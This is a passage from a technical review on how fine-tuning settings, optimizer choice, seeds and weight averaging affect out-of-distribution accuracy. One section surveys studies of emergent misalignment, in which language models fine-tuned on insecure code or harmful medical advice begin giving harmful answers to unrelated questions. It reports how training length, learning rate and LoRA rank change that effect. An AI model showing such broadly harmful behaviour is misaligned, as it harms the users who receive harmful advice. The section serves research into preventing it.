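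Since the learning rate η and the curvature *h* appear only as a product, starting where the loss has higher curvature should have the same effect as raising the learning rate. This may explain catastrophic overtraining, in which more pre-training makes a model worse after fine-tuning. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, and Rofin and colleagues found that the curvature rises as the rate falls. In SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights, the loss of general ability after fine-tuning jumped at the point in pre-training where the developers began to lower the learning rate. Rofin and colleagues note that this is only a correlation, since they did not repeat the pre-training with a different schedule. If the lower rate is the cause, a low learning rate protects distant accuracy when used in fine-tuning, but using one late in pre-training makes the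 model lose more general ability when it is later fine-tuned.

### Training length

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, tested pre-trained image networks after every epoch of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Effective robustness rose at first and then faded. This rise and fall appeared with every architecture they tried, and they report that it was not sensitive to the learning rate, the loss function, or whether they trained the whole network or only its last layer. Networks trained from random weights never gained much effective robustness.

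This does not mean that stopping early gives the best distant accuracy, because ID and distant accuracy both kept rising while effective robustness faded. Take the line from the previous section, which predicts 76.6% distant accuracy at 90% ID accuracy and 84.5% at 95%. The following figures for a fine-tuning run are invented:

| Point in training | ID accuracy | Distant accuracy | Effective robustness |
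|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 90% | 80.0% | 3.4 points |
| End | 95% | 84.5% | 0 points |

Stopping this run halfway to preserve its effective robustness would lower distant accuracy by 4.5 points. The lost robustness still matters, because a network that kept its 3.4-point advantage until the end would score almost 88%. Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to keep the advantage at high ID accuracy, but none worked.

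The halfway network differs from the finished one in more than overall accuracy. At their peak, the robust networks correctly classified about 10% of the examples that every ordinary network in the comparison got wrong. Continued fine-tuning therefore seems to replace some of the pre-trained network's ways of recognising things with those that other networks learn from ImageNet.

How much of the advantage remains after fine-tuning depends on the distant test. When Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned one large network on ImageNet, its effective robustness disappeared on ImageNet-V2 but not on ObjectNet or on ImageNet-R, a collection of art and other renderings. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast among 55 published pre-trained networks that had been fine-tuned on ImageNet. None had more than 1.8 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, but several had much more on sketches.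 ImageNet-V2 pictures look like ImageNet pictures, so the fine-tuning data probably determine most of the answers there, and the starting weights matter less than they do for sketches.

The choice of network and data changed the height of the peak more than the optimization settings did. Larger networks and networks pre-trained on larger, more varied datasets had higher peaks. Fine-tuning on the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images gave higher effective robustness but lower in-distribution accuracy than fine-tuning on 5,000 random ones.

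### Weight decay

If a weight gets no gradient from the training loss, weight decay multiplies it by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. The same λ can therefore have very different effects at different learning rates. With λ = 0.1, such a weight shrinks to 37% of its starting value over 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, but keeps 99% of it at a learning rate of 0.00001.

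In *Rank2Replace*, Feng, Liao and Lin (2026) varied both settings while testing image classifiers that tend to learn shortcuts. One of their data sets, Waterbirds, contains pictures of land birds and water birds, mostly against matching backgrounds. Researchers divide such data into groups, such as water birds on land, and report accuracy on the worst group, which usually consists of pictures on which the shortcut fails.

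Feng and colleagues trained small classifiers on frozen features using several methods designed to discourage shortcuts. Two of these were IRM, which favours cues that predict the label equally well in every environment, and Group DRO, which gives most weight to the group with the highest loss. The team tried each method with three learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.001, and three weight decays, 0, 0.001 and 0.1. The table shows some of the largest effects of raising weight decay from 0 to 0.1, averaged over four data sets and three seeds.

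| Method | Learning rate | Worst group, no decay | Worst group, decay of 0.1 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | 0.001 | 51.12% | 60.50% | +9.38 |
| Group DRO | 0.0001 | 53.39% | 58.21% | +4.82 |
| Group DRO | 0.001 | 58.29% | 49.25% | −9.04 |

For IRM, the average accuracy over all groups hardly changed, moving from 72.09% to 72.16%, even though accuracy in the worst group rose by nine points. In a data set with four groups, this can happen only if the other groups lose about three points each. Weight decay therefore seems to have raised accuracy in some groups and lowered it in others.

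This is strong evidence that weight decay can matter, but weaker evidence that distant accuracy is sensitive to small changes. A weight decay of 0.1 is a hundred times the middle value in the grid, and an increase from zero can't be expressed as a multiple. The average over groups also differs from ordinary in-distribution accuracy because it weights rare and common groups equally.

Much of IRM's gain also came from a poor starting point. At a different learning rate, IRM reached 57.64% in the worst group without weight decay, and the best result with a decay of 0.1 was only 2.9 points higher. Three seeds at that learning rate had a standard deviation of 2.8 points. If the spread is similar elsewhere in the grid, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the nine-point changes are unlikely to be chance, but the 2.9-point improvement could easily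 be.

The Group DRO results show why studying one setting at a time is risky. Raising the learning rate tenfold and adding weight decay each raised accuracy on the worst group by about five points on its own, but doing both made it worse than doing neither. A weight decay of 0.1 lowered accuracy at every learning rate for both DFR, which retrains the last layer on balanced data, and Rank2Replace, the method Feng and colleagues propose.

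Rank2Replace also shows that sensitivity to training settings depends on the training method. It replaces less relevant parts of a picture with parts of other pictures during training, so background cues no longer reliably predict the label. Without weight decay, changing its learning rate by a factor of 100 moved its worst-group accuracy by at most 0.85 points, compared with 6.52 points for IRM. This may be because swapping backgrounds removes shortcuts that ordinary training data allow, so the settings have less influence on what the network learns.

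More weight decay does not seem to help consistently. In the bracket task, it pushed some networks towards the counting rule and others towards the nesting rule, depending on how many layers they had.

### Optimizer

Switching optimizers can change which cues a network uses even when both optimizers fit the training data perfectly. Suppose that a linear model has one reliable cue of size 1 and three misleading cues of size 0.5, and that all four agree in training. With all weights starting at zero, SGD moves each weight in proportion to the size of its cue. AdamW rescales the steps, so it moves all four weights equally. Training without weight decay then gives these results:

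| Optimizer | Output from the reliable cue | Output from the other three | Total when they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| AdamW | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 |

Both models output 1 on the training example. When the three misleading cues point the other way, the SGD model is right and the AdamW model is wrong. AdamW could do better with different cues, for example if the reliable cue were one of the small ones.

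Muon, a newer optimizer, equalizes steps in another way. It treats the weights of a layer as a matrix and adjusts each update so that it has about the same size in every direction. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, trained small GPT-2 language models with AdamW and with Muon, choosing the best learning rate and weight decay for each. In one comparison, the two models had almost the same loss on held-out text, 3.51 for AdamW and 3.48 for Muon, but very different weights. Zhang and colleagues measured how evenly a weight matrix spreads over its directions with the stable rank,

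Σσᵢ² / σ_max²,

where the σᵢ are the matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches its main directions. The stable rank was 61 with AdamW and 140 with Muon.

In a tiny network and data set constructed as an example, the solutions that suit AdamW and those that suit Muon both fit the data perfectly, but every path between them crosses a barrier of higher loss. In the GPT-2 models, a path with only slightly raised loss connects the two kinds of solution once the corresponding parts of the networks are matched up.

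These results don't show which optimizer gives better accuracy on distant text. Zhang and colleagues tested models along the path on text from a different source, and found that the models in between had lower loss than the weighted average of the two endpoints' losses. This finding is about mixing two models, and the better endpoint might still do as well as the mixture. A direct test would compare the optimizers on distant data at the same ordinary loss, with several seeds for each.

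The CIFAR-10 grids give more direct evidence that the optimizer matters for distant accuracy. For most architectures, the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on new classes changed sign with the optimizer. But the learning rates also differed, so the optimizer may not be the only cause.

### The sceptical view and emergent misalignment

Some researchers who fine-tune language models doubt that training settings matter much for general behaviour. They think hyperparameters affect how quickly training loss falls, and perhaps how closely test loss follows it, but rarely change what a model learns at a higher level.

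Emergent misalignment is a useful test of this view. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers can therefore measure whether a training setting affects how well a model learns the narrow task without affecting its behaviour elsewhere, or the reverse. For the distant examples, they measure how often or how badly the model misbehaves instead of its accuracy.

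Two papers support sceptics who doubt that training settings matter much. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) fine-tuned models such as Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice, using different learning schedules. Misalignment usually rose as training loss fell, and the schedule made little further difference. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) compared two orderings of the training data for small models of an artificial language. One ordering led to stronger rule-following after fine-tuning, even when the learning rate varied by a factor of 10 and the batch size by a factor of 20, with ten seeds for each setting. These settings may still have changed the size of the difference.

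Some distant failures also persist under every setting tried. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) trained a language model with 1.7 billion weights on 200 examples of tasks such as recognising palindromes. It tried eight learning rates, each ten times smaller than the last, and five batch sizes. Even the best accuracy for each task and length showed the same decline as sequences grew longer, and on one task the model never did better than chance. Tuning mainly changed accuracy on short sequences. This resembles the BERT runs on passive sentences, where no seed helped.

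The strongest evidence against the sceptics concerns training length. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps, with two seeds each, and tested copies saved during training. A separate language model scored the copies' completions of 240 neutral prompts on a scale from 0 to 10. Schreiber and Goldstein counted as emergent misalignment only the difference between a model trained on insecure code and the same model trained on secure code.

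By step 8, DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, had learned 93% of the task with one seed and all of it with the other, and neither run showed significant misalignment. By the end of training, after five times as many steps, the difference in scores had grown to 3.1 and 4.4 points. Counting each seed separately, seven runs became misaligned, and stopping early would have avoided significant misalignment in five of them while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. However, a difference too small to be significant may not be zero, and Schreiber and Goldstein found the safe stopping points from the misalignment scores themselves.

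The seed also mattered. Of the 12 models, two became significantly misaligned with both seeds and three with only one.

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the learning rate. OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not provide copies saved partway through training, so they trained GPT-4o with 0.03 times the default learning rate. The misalignment gap fell 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56, while the model kept 97.7% of its task performance. A developer who checked only the task score would have seen almost no difference. However, they tried only one lower rate, and it was far below the default.

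Stopping early and lowering the learning rate may both work simply because the model learns less, rather than something different. A task score can level off while the training loss continues to fall, because the model becomes more confident in answers it already gets right. If misalignment depends on the loss, as *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* suggests, models with similar task scores could therefore differ in misalignment. Ruling out this explanation would require comparing models at the same training loss, as Rofin and colleagues did for general ability. Their result counts against it, although it concerns forgotten skills rather than misalignment.

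*BLOCK-EM* (2026) gives another example of the effect of training length. The method penalizes changes in selected internal features linked to misalignment. This kept misalignment low for one epoch, but misalignment returned when training continued for several. The longer runs used a constant learning rate of 0.0000375, while the shorter ones started at twice that rate and fell steadily to zero. The average rate over the first epoch was therefore the same, but the runs differed in schedule as well as length.

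### Adapter rank

The effect of a LoRA adapter's rank is harder to explain on the sceptical view. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix, and the rank is the number of columns in the first and rows in the second. For a 5,000 by 5,000 weight matrix, training adjusts 10,000 numbers at rank 1, 640,000 at rank 64, and all 25 million in full fine-tuning. Some researchers have suggested that a low rank causes emergent misalignment by forcing a model to learn a more general solution.

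In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 on insecure code with four different ranks. They then asked each resulting model eight open-ended questions that did not mention code, collecting 800 answers per rank.

| Rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Insecure-code rate |
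|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

Misalignment was lowest at rank 64, where the model produced the most insecure code, so misalignment did not simply follow how well a model had learned its task. Models trained with higher ranks answered more often in code, which cannot count as a misaligned opinion, but misalignment fell as rank increased even among answers in ordinary prose (middle column).

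With 800 answers, the standard error is about 1.1 points at rank 1 and 0.4 points at rank 64, so sampling error can't explain the difference between them. The smaller differences between neighbouring ranks are less certain. Rank 32 gave 5.1% in this experiment but 3.4% in the main comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning, and some of the study's results come from a single seed. Moving from the lowest rank, 1, to the highest, 64, is also not a small change. Drake and Eberstadt compared models after the same amount of training, not at the same training loss.

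To explain the result, they propose that a model with few adjustable numbers may not be able to build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so it strengthens a general tendency towards bad behaviour that it already has. A model with more adjustable numbers can learn the narrow skill without strengthening that tendency. To test this, they found the direction in the model's internal activity that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones, and compared it with the direction in which training moved the model. The cosine between the two directions, which would be 1 if they matched exactly, fell from 0.17 at rank 1 to 0.05 at rank 64. With full fine-tuning it was −0.10, so the model moved slightly away from misalignment.

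Full fine-tuning on insecure code produced misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time. Changing the learning rate by a factor of 5 and training for one to three epochs made little difference, and the rate never rose above 1.6% of coherent prose answers. The choice between full fine-tuning and a low-rank adapter mattered more.

The effect of rank depended on model size. In the versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion weights, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank, so testing only those models would not have revealed the effect.

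The effect of training settings also depended on the training data. When Drake and Eberstadt replaced the insecure code with harmful medical advice, full fine-tuning made about 22% of the 32-billion-weight model's answers misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein found a similar contrast for training length. All 12 of the models they trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task, and stopping early never prevented this without losing more than a tenth of the task performance. Bad medical advice is openly harmful, so a model is unlikely to learn to give it without learning something about causing harm. A model can learn to write insecure code either as a narrow skill or as part of a broader tendency, so the training settings have more influence on which one it learns.

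## Choosing and stabilising models without distant test data

Developers who train several networks usually keep the one with the highest ID accuracy. Whether that network also has good distant accuracy depends on how closely the two accuracies go together among the candidates. Suppose that both follow normal distributions with a correlation of ρ, and that distant accuracy has a standard deviation of σ. The candidate with the highest ID accuracy out of *n* then has an expected distant accuracy of

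average + ρσ*m*,

where *m* is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.54 for ten candidates. If σ is 6 points, choosing the best of ten by ID accuracy adds 8.3 points of distant accuracy when ρ is 0.9, but only 0.9 points when ρ is 0.1. The correlation is high in large collections of very different models, such as those that Miller and colleagues plotted. Among networks that differ only in their seed, it may be close to zero, and the choice is then close to arbitrary.

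Choosing a model by ID accuracy can also lower its accuracy on distant examples. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, on ImageNet. Even without fine-tuning, CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a lemon". Two learning rates that differed by a factor of 10 gave ImageNet accuracies that differed by at most 0.3 points, but accuracy on distant pictures of the same classes differed by as much as 8 points. Raising the learning rate by a factor of 300, from a very low value, raised accuracy on ImageNet by 5 points and lowered it on the distant pictures by 8 points.

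### Three rules for choosing settings

A developer whose training data come from several sources can hold one source back as a stand-in for distant data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared this with two other ways of choosing settings. Each of their seven image collections contains several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same classes. They hid one domain for the final test, trained on the others, and repeated this for every domain. The three rules were:

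- Training-domain validation: choose the settings with the best accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains. This amounts to choosing by ID accuracy.
- Leave one domain out: train several times with the same settings, each time without one of the training domains, and measure accuracy on the missing one. Choose the settings with the best average, then retrain on all the training domains.
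- Test-domain validation: choose the settings with the best accuracy on held-out examples from the hidden domain.

They tried 20 random settings for each of nine training methods and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives the average accuracy of four methods on the hidden domains and their ranks among the nine. CORAL and MMD push the features of different domains towards the same distribution. Feng and colleagues tested IRM, among other methods, with different weight decays.

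| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave one domain out | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% (3rd) | 63.8% (4th) | 68.9% (6th) |
| CORAL | 67.2% (1st) | 63.9% (3rd) | 69.1% (joint 3rd) |
| MMD | 66.8% (joint 4th) | 64.7% (1st) | 69.4% (1st) |
| IRM | 66.0% (8th) | 62.9% (6th) | 69.2% (2nd) |

IRM rises from eighth under training-domain validation to second under test-domain validation, almost entirely because of Colored MNIST, the digits whose colours mislead in testing. Its accuracy on that collection rises from 51.8% to 70.2%. Some of IRM's settings evidently reduced the reliance on colour, but colour is useful in the training domains, so those settings had no advantage in ID accuracy. Without Colored MNIST, IRM would come last of the nine even under test-domain validation.

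The ranks also exaggerate small differences. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method for improving accuracy on distant examples is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings.

With ordinary training, choosing models by leave-one-domain-out validation gave accuracy 3.2 points lower than choosing them by ID validation. Colored MNIST accounts for about 2.5 of those points. A held-out domain is a good stand-in for the test domain only if it differs from the remaining training domains in the way the test domain does.

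### Why tuning on the distant test invalidates it

Test-domain validation gave the highest scores, but those scores don't estimate how well a network would do on a source nobody has sampled, because the developer chose the model using labelled examples from the test domain. A developer with unlimited access to such examples could train on them instead.

The highest of several scores also overestimates accuracy on average. If 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 60% and the developer compares them on 500 distant examples, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 4 points too high on average. Scoring the chosen setting again on a fresh sample from the same source would remove this bias, but the setting would still have been chosen to suit that source.

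Comparisons are unfair when only one method uses test-domain validation. IRM's 69.2% with test-domain validation looks 2.2 points better than ordinary training's 67.0% with training-domain validation, but the difference is 0.3 points when both use test-domain validation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore limited each method to 20 evaluations on the test domain and did not let it choose when to stop training. They still refused to treat the results as a valid benchmark.

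### A small distant validation set

A developer can avoid this problem by tuning on one distant source and testing on another. *AutoFT* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) did this by searching over fine-tuning procedures. Each procedure had its own learning rate, weight decay, seed and coefficients for nine loss terms, two of which penalize moving away from the pre-trained weights. For the iWildCam animal photographs, the search tried 500 procedures for ten training steps each and scored them on 1,000 photographs from cameras absent from training. *AutoFT* then fine-tuned CLIP fully with the best procedure and tested it on photographs from a third set of cameras.

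The scores below are macro F1, which combines missed animals and false alarms for each species and then averages over species.

| Fine-tuning procedure | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| AutoFT, tuned on familiar cameras | 52.3 | 35.8 |
| AutoFT, tuned on other new cameras | 51.0 | 38.3 |

The last two rows differ only in the validation set. Tuning on distant photographs lowered the score by 1.3 points on familiar cameras and raised it by 2.5 on new ones. A developer who looked only at the ID score would have chosen the procedure that does worse on new cameras.

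The validation set can be small, but the kind of pictures in it matters. With 200 photographs the score on new cameras was 37.2, and with 10,000 it was 37.8, slightly below the result with 1,000. A procedure tuned on satellite photographs reached only 35.5 on the wildlife cameras. On CIFAR-10, Choi and colleagues tuned with 100 pictures from five sources and tested on two newer copies of the data set. Ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures gave 95.1%. The four distant sources gave between 94.5% and 95.5%, and two of them did worse than the ordinary pictures.

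### Averaging predictions

A developer can run several networks on each picture and average their class scores instead of choosing one network. Suppose that, on one distant example, networks with different seeds give outputs with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and that a positive output is correct. A single network is right 58% of the time. The average of 25 networks has a standard deviation of 0.1, so it is right 84% of the time. If the mean were −0.1 instead, averaging would lower the chance of being right from 42% to 16%.

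Averaging reduces the differences between runs and strengthens whatever tendency they share. On the swapped sentences in HANS, where the BERT runs averaged 19% accuracy, most runs usually give the wrong answer, so an average of all 100 would probably have stable but low accuracy. It would also take 100 times as much computation to use as a single model.

### Averaging weights

Averaging the weights themselves produces a single network, which costs no more to use than any other. In their 2021 paper, Wortsman and colleagues mixed the weights θ₀ of the original CLIP network with the weights θ₁ of the fine-tuned one:

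θ(*t*) = (1 − *t*)θ₀ + *t*θ₁.

The method, called WiSE-FT, gives the original network at *t* = 0 and the fine-tuned one at *t* = 1. The distant tests were ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong.

| Network | ImageNet | Average of five distant tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
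| Equal mixture, *t* = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The equal mixture beat the fine-tuned network by 0.6 points on ImageNet and 8.3 points on the distant tests. Gains on the distant tests ranged from 2.7 points on ImageNet-V2 to 14.5 on ImageNet-A.

When fine-tuning changes only the last layer, the output is linear in the changed weights, so mixing the original and fine-tuned weights is the same as mixing the two networks' outputs. In that case, Wortsman and colleagues found that the fine-tuned network was more confident on ImageNet and the original on distant pictures. If one network gives the correct class a lead of 3 and the other gives a wrong class a lead of 1, their average still favours the correct class, so the mixture tends to give the answer of whichever network is better suited to the picture.

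The mixture also makes the learning rate matter less. Mixing removed the trade-off between accuracy on ImageNet and on distant test data at the higher of two learning rates, which was 10 times the lower one. No other setting in the sweep did better than the best mixtures.

The developer still has to choose *t*, and choosing it by ID accuracy can lose the benefit of mixing. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when nothing is known about the distant data, and report that this value raised the score on new iWildCam cameras by 6.2 points. Choi and colleagues repeated the method with a smaller CLIP network and chose *t* by ID validation accuracy. Mixing left their score on new cameras unchanged at 35.0, presumably because this choice of *t* gave the fully fine-tuned network. On ImageNet, mixing with *t* chosen the same way raised accuracy on distant data from 54.8% to 61.3%.

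### Model soups

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, fine-tuned a small CLIP network 72 times on ImageNet, with random choices of learning rate, weight decay, number of epochs, label smoothing and data augmentation, then averaged weights across the resulting networks. A uniform soup averages all 72. A greedy soup starts with the network that has the best ID validation accuracy and tries adding the others in order, keeping each one only if the soup's validation accuracy does not fall; in this experiment, it kept five networks.

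| Network | ImageNet | Average of five distant tests |
|---|---|---|
| Best single network on ImageNet | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Second best on ImageNet | 79.89% | 43.87% |
| Soup of all 72 networks (uniform) | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Soup of five networks (greedy) | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Average of all 72 networks' predictions | 81.19% | 50.77% |

The two best single networks differ by half a point on ImageNet and four points on the distant tests. The greedy soup, made without any distant data, beat the better of them by 0.7 points on ImageNet and 2.9 on the distant tests. It matched the distant accuracy of averaging the predictions of all 72 networks, with a fraction of the compute.

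The benefit was smaller for ViT-G, a much larger network. The greedy soup beat the network with the best validation accuracy by 0.2 points on ImageNet and 0.6 on the distant tests. Even so, the soup averaged 85.02% on the distant tests, higher than any single network in the sweep, including the one a developer would have picked by looking at those tests (84.68%).

### Why weight averaging fails across basins

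Averaging weights makes sense only if the same weight does a similar job in each network. Take a network with two hidden neurons,

*f*(*x*) = *u*₁ReLU(*w*₁*x*) + *u*₂ReLU(*w*₂*x*).

With *w* = (1, −1) and *u* = (1, −1), the network outputs *x*. Swapping the two neurons gives *w* = (−1, 1) and *u* = (−1, 1), and the output is still *x*. But averaging the two sets of weights makes every weight zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. Averaging the two networks' predictions instead gives *x*.

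Averaging the weights of networks trained from different random initialisations typically gives accuracy no better than random guessing. Differences in neuron order cannot be the whole cause, since Kwok and colleagues still found barriers between networks after reordering the neurons to match. Networks fine-tuned from the same starting point usually stay in one basin, which is why averaging their weights into a model soup can work.

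For an equal mixture of two networks, Wortsman and colleagues derived an approximate comparison with averaging predictions. Leaving out a scaling factor, it is

soup loss − prediction-average loss ≈ ⅛(*V* − *C*).

*C* is the curvature of the soup's loss along the line between the networks. *V* measures how unevenly the two networks' scores differ across the classes to which the soup assigns high probability. If the loss curves upwards, *C* is positive and favours the soup. At the top of a barrier, *C* is negative and both terms favour averaging predictions. The approximation requires class scores to change almost linearly between the networks, and it fitted poorly at the highest learning rate, where barriers were most common.

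A greedy soup usually avoids barriers, because adding a network from another basin lowers validation accuracy. This protects ID accuracy but doesn't ensure the soup is in the better basin for distant data. The BERT runs that Juneja and colleagues studied started from the same pre-trained model and still formed two clusters with different rules. A greedy soup of those runs would probably stay in the cluster of whichever run had the best ID accuracy.

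These comparisons are several years old and mostly concern CLIP-style image networks, so the sizes of the gains may not hold for current models. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the method to language models for a different purpose. It mixes an early fine-tuning checkpoint, which gives more varied answers, with a later one, which is more often right on its first attempt. The mixture was a better starting point for reinforcement learning than either checkpoint alone. The experiments used mathematics problems and did not compare accuracy on close and distant test examples.

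### Training networks to disagree

When ordinary training almost always finds the same shortcut, neither choosing among its networks nor averaging them will help much. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, therefore trained several networks together and penalized them for using the same features. For two networks, the penalty at an input *x* is

cos²(∇*f*₁(*x*), ∇*f*₂(*x*)),

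where ∇*f* shows how the output changes with each part of the input. In the two-cue model from earlier, the gradient is simply (*w*₁, *w*₂). Two copies that both use the weights (½, ½) get the maximum penalty of 1. A copy with weights (1, 0) and another with (0, 1) get no penalty, and both still fit the training data perfectly.

With images, networks can satisfy this penalty by relying on different isolated pixels, which is useless. A second penalty therefore keeps each gradient within the directions in which real pictures vary. Estimating those directions requires unlabelled pictures, preferably including some from the distant source.

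Teney and colleagues tested the method on collages of four small pictures showing a digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In training, all four pictures always indicated the same label, but in each of four tests only one did. Networks trained in the ordinary way used the digit and scored about 50%, or chance, on the other three tests, so they averaged 62.5% across the four tests. When eight networks were trained to differ and then fine-tuned, the best network for each test scored 84.8% on average. Training directly on data from the tests gave 85.5%.

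When only the final classifier was retrained on frozen features of the Camelyon17 tissue patches, the best accuracy at the test hospital rose from 68.4% with ordinary training to 81.6% with both penalties.

All these figures depend on using labels from the test data to choose the best network. The method produces better candidates but does not choose among them, and on Camelyon17 the best candidate for one new hospital was typically not the best for another. A small number of test labels may be enough to make that choice, however. In a few repeated experiments, Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of the test hospital's data, fewer than 1,000 patches, and accuracy on those patches correlated at 0.9987 with accuracy on the rest.

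A developer who has unlabelled distant pictures can save further work by labelling only those on which two networks disagree, because only those pictures can make the networks' accuracies differ. If the networks disagree on 10% of the pictures, labelling 100 of these disagreements gives about as much information about which network is better as labelling 1,000 pictures chosen at random.

A developer with no distant data at all can only look for signs in the networks themselves, such as attention patterns, barriers between training runs or the geometric measures of Chou and colleagues. Each of these works for some networks and fails for others.

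### Do lucky seeds stay lucky?

Keeping the best of several seeds helps only if its advantage carries over to new examples. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, tested this for certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a program can prove that no change below a certain size alters the network's answer. They trained ten networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ten on pictures of the Martian surface with or without frost. Within each group of ten, the networks differed only in seed.

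The standard deviation of the MNIST networks' accuracies was 0.057 points, while that of their certified robustness was up to 28.9 points, depending on the size of the change to the input. Le and Cao split the 100 test inputs into halves and correlated the networks' scores on the two. For MNIST the correlation was at least 0.966, so seeds that scored well on one half tended to score well on the other. For Mars Frost it was as low as 0.311.

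Noise may explain much of that contrast. On 100 inputs, independent variation alone can produce a standard deviation of up to about 5 points. Where the correlation was lowest, the Mars Frost networks had a standard deviation of 5.9 points, so many of their differences could be due to the particular test inputs. The MNIST differences were far too large to explain this way. Ten seeds are also too few to measure a weak correlation, as the 95% interval around 0.311 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8. Both halves came from the same source, so a high correlation does not show that a seed that does well on them would also do well on distant data from another source. Jordan's ImageNet networks suggest that such a seed often would not, since runs that did well on sketches did no better than others on ObjectNet.

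### How many runs to report

Seed variation also weakens claims that one method beats another. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated comparisons between single networks for medical images. They added the seed variances of the two methods, δ_A² and δ_B², to the usual squared error from limited test data:

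SE² = SE²_test + δ_A² + δ_B².

If each method has a seed standard deviation of 1 point, the last two terms alone give a standard error of 1.4 points. Even with unlimited test data, the observed difference would have to exceed 2.3 points to keep the chance of a false claim below 5%. In the simulations, which used limited test sets, it had to exceed 3 points. With a seed standard deviation of 6 points, as in the invented distant test at the start, the minimum for unlimited test data would rise from 2.3 to 14 points.

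The 1-point figure comes from studies with 16 to 188 test cases, so some of it is probably noise that would shrink with more cases. Sanchez and colleagues accept that they may overstate the problem for large test sets. Their calculation applies to single networks, but a researcher comparing training methods can average over several runs.

The number of runs needed follows from the spread. If distant accuracy has a standard deviation of σ between runs, the average of *k* runs has a standard error of σ/√*k*. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*k*), and its 95% interval extends about 1.96 times that far on either side. To measure the difference to within ±*h* points, each method therefore needs

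*k* = 2(1.96σ/*h*)² runs.

In the invented case, doubling the learning rate lowered average distant accuracy by eight points, and σ was 6. Five runs at each learning rate measure that change only to within about ±7.4 points. Measuring it to within ±3 points takes 31 runs at each learning rate, and ±1 point takes 277. Adding test examples would not reduce the number of runs needed, because it would not reduce the real differences between runs.

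The calculation needs a value for σ, and a few runs give a poor estimate of it. If five runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, the 95% interval for σ is about 3.6 to 17 points. Publishing every run's ID and distant accuracy is therefore better than publishing only an average and an error bar. This matters most when runs fall into two groups, as in the counting task, because the useful figure is then the share of runs that fail. If one run in ten fails, a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires 29 runs.
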